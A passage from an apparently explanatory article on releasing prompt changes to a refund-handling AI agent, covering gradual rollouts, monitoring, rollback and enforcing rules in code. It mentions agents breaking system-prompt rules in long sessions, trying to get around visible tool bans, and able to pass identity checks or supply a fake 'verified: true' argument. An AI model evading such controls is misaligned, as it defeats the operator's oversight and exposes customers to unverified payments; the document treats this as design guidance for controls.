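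One team told Pan and colleagues that it ran older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its workflows. A team can do this only until the provider retires the old model.

In a gradual release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's over the same period, and increases the share if nothing looks wrong. This tests the agent under conditions that a test suite may leave out, such as real customers, current data and conversations that resume after a long break. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm.

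A gradual release relies on real outcomes, so some users have to experience a regression before the operator can measure it. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. If the share of refunds without an identity check jumps from 1% to 20%, about ten of the new version's 50 refunds on the first day will lack one, and the shop will see the problem quickly. If the share rises only to 2%, the shop needs about 1,600 refunds under the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting that many takes about a month, during which the new version issues about 32 unverified refunds, twice the usual number.

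Monitoring can catch only problems that leave a trace soon enough to act on. A missing call to verify_identity shows up in the log immediately, but a payment to an impostor may not be discovered until the real customer complains weeks later. Teams that use a model to judge live outputs often send experts the ones the model is unsure about, along with a random sample of the rest to catch cases where it is confident but wrong.

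### What rollback leaves behind

If the new version does badly, the operator can restore the old one within minutes, but this doesn't return money or recall emails that the agent has already sent. The shop can ask a customer to repay a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse. The old version also has to continue conversations already in progress, in which the new version may have made promises that the old one would not have made.

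Undoing an agent's work takes planning, even within one computer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that saves each file's contents before changing it. This log misses changes made by commands, such as a package installation that rewrites other files, so OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project's files at each step that modifies them. The snapshots don't cover anything outside the project, such as a message the agent has sent.

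### Moving a rule into code

For irreversible actions, it is safer to prevent the mistake. Bui reports that agents routinely break instructions in the system prompt after 30 or more tool calls, and that short reminders just before a decision work better. These observations come from building one agent, without published measurements, but they suggest that an important rule should not depend only on a sentence at the start of a long conversation.

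OpenDev enforces some rules in its scaffold, which can hide a tool from the model or run a script that blocks a call before it takes effect. Bui prefers hiding tools where possible, because a model may try to get around a ban on a tool that is visible to it. Company teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues set similar limits, giving some agents read-only access or a restricted interface to the company's systems.

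For `process_refund` to reject requests without an identity check, the check must depend on something the model can't supply. If `verify_identity` accepts an email address and the order record contains one, the agent can pass the check without the customer. If the shop instead sends a one-time code to that address, the agent has to get the code from someone who can read messages sent there. `process_refund` should then look up the result of the check in the shop's own records, since a model could fill in an argument such as "verified: true".

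The rule must also cover every route to the same action. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 projects gave their agents overlapping ways to do similar things, such as a file tool and a command line that can both change files. A control on one route may not apply to the other. They recommend attaching controls to the thing that needs protection and adding a test that fails if somebody removes the control. The shop would therefore put the check in front of the payment account, so that it also applies to any refund tool the payment company adds later.

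A rule in code also makes some regressions easier to see. If a prompt edit leads the agent to skip identity checks, process_refund returns errors, and the shop can count them. Customers may still get worse service, for example if the agent tells them the refund system is down.

### One new line, from edit to release

Suppose customers complain that the refund agent asks for things they have already told it. The shop drafts a new line for the system prompt: "Don't ask customers for information we already have." With invented results, the process might go like this:

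1. **Write down the expected effects.** The agent should repeat fewer questions. The edit should not change who gets a refund, how often the agent properly verifies a customer, or how it answers questions about delivery.
2. **Test the riskiest step.** The shop takes 40 recorded conversations that stop just before the identity check and asks the model for its next response five times in each. With the old prompt, the agent asks for the customer's email address in 196 of 200 responses. With the new line it does so in only 150. In the other 50, it copies the address from the order record, which is indeed information the shop already has.
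3. **Correct the wording.** The shop changes the line to "Don't ask customers to repeat something they have told you in this conversation." It tests this and two paraphrases on the same recordings. All three lead the agent to ask for the address between 194 and 197 times, so the shop keeps the first.
4. **Run whole conversations.** The shop runs 600 simulated conversations with each prompt, alternating between them and using the full set of tools. A contract check requires the details passed to verify_identity to appear in the customer's own messages. The old prompt passes 588 runs and the new one 586. The difference could easily be chance, but the results are also compatible with a real loss of up to two percentage points.
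5. **Protect the payment.** Two points would mean 20 more unverified refunds a day, so the shop first introduces the one-time code and makes the payment system refuse any refund without it. It then repeats the test of whole conversations, because the new check changes what the agent has to do.
6. **Release gradually.** The shop gives the new prompt to 5% of customers. Normally the payment system blocks about 1% of attempted refunds. After three days it has blocked six of 150 in the new group, where one or two would be usual.
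7. **Roll back and investigate.** The shop restores the old prompt and reads the six conversations. All of them resumed after a long break, when the scaffold had replaced the earlier messages with a summary. The summary mentioned that the customer had given an email address, so the agent assumed that the identity check was complete and never sent the code. None of the simulated conversations had included a break.

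The payment system stopped all six refunds, so the shop has no money to recover, but the six customers are still waiting for their refunds. The shop adds their conversations, including the breaks, to the test suite before trying another version of the line.
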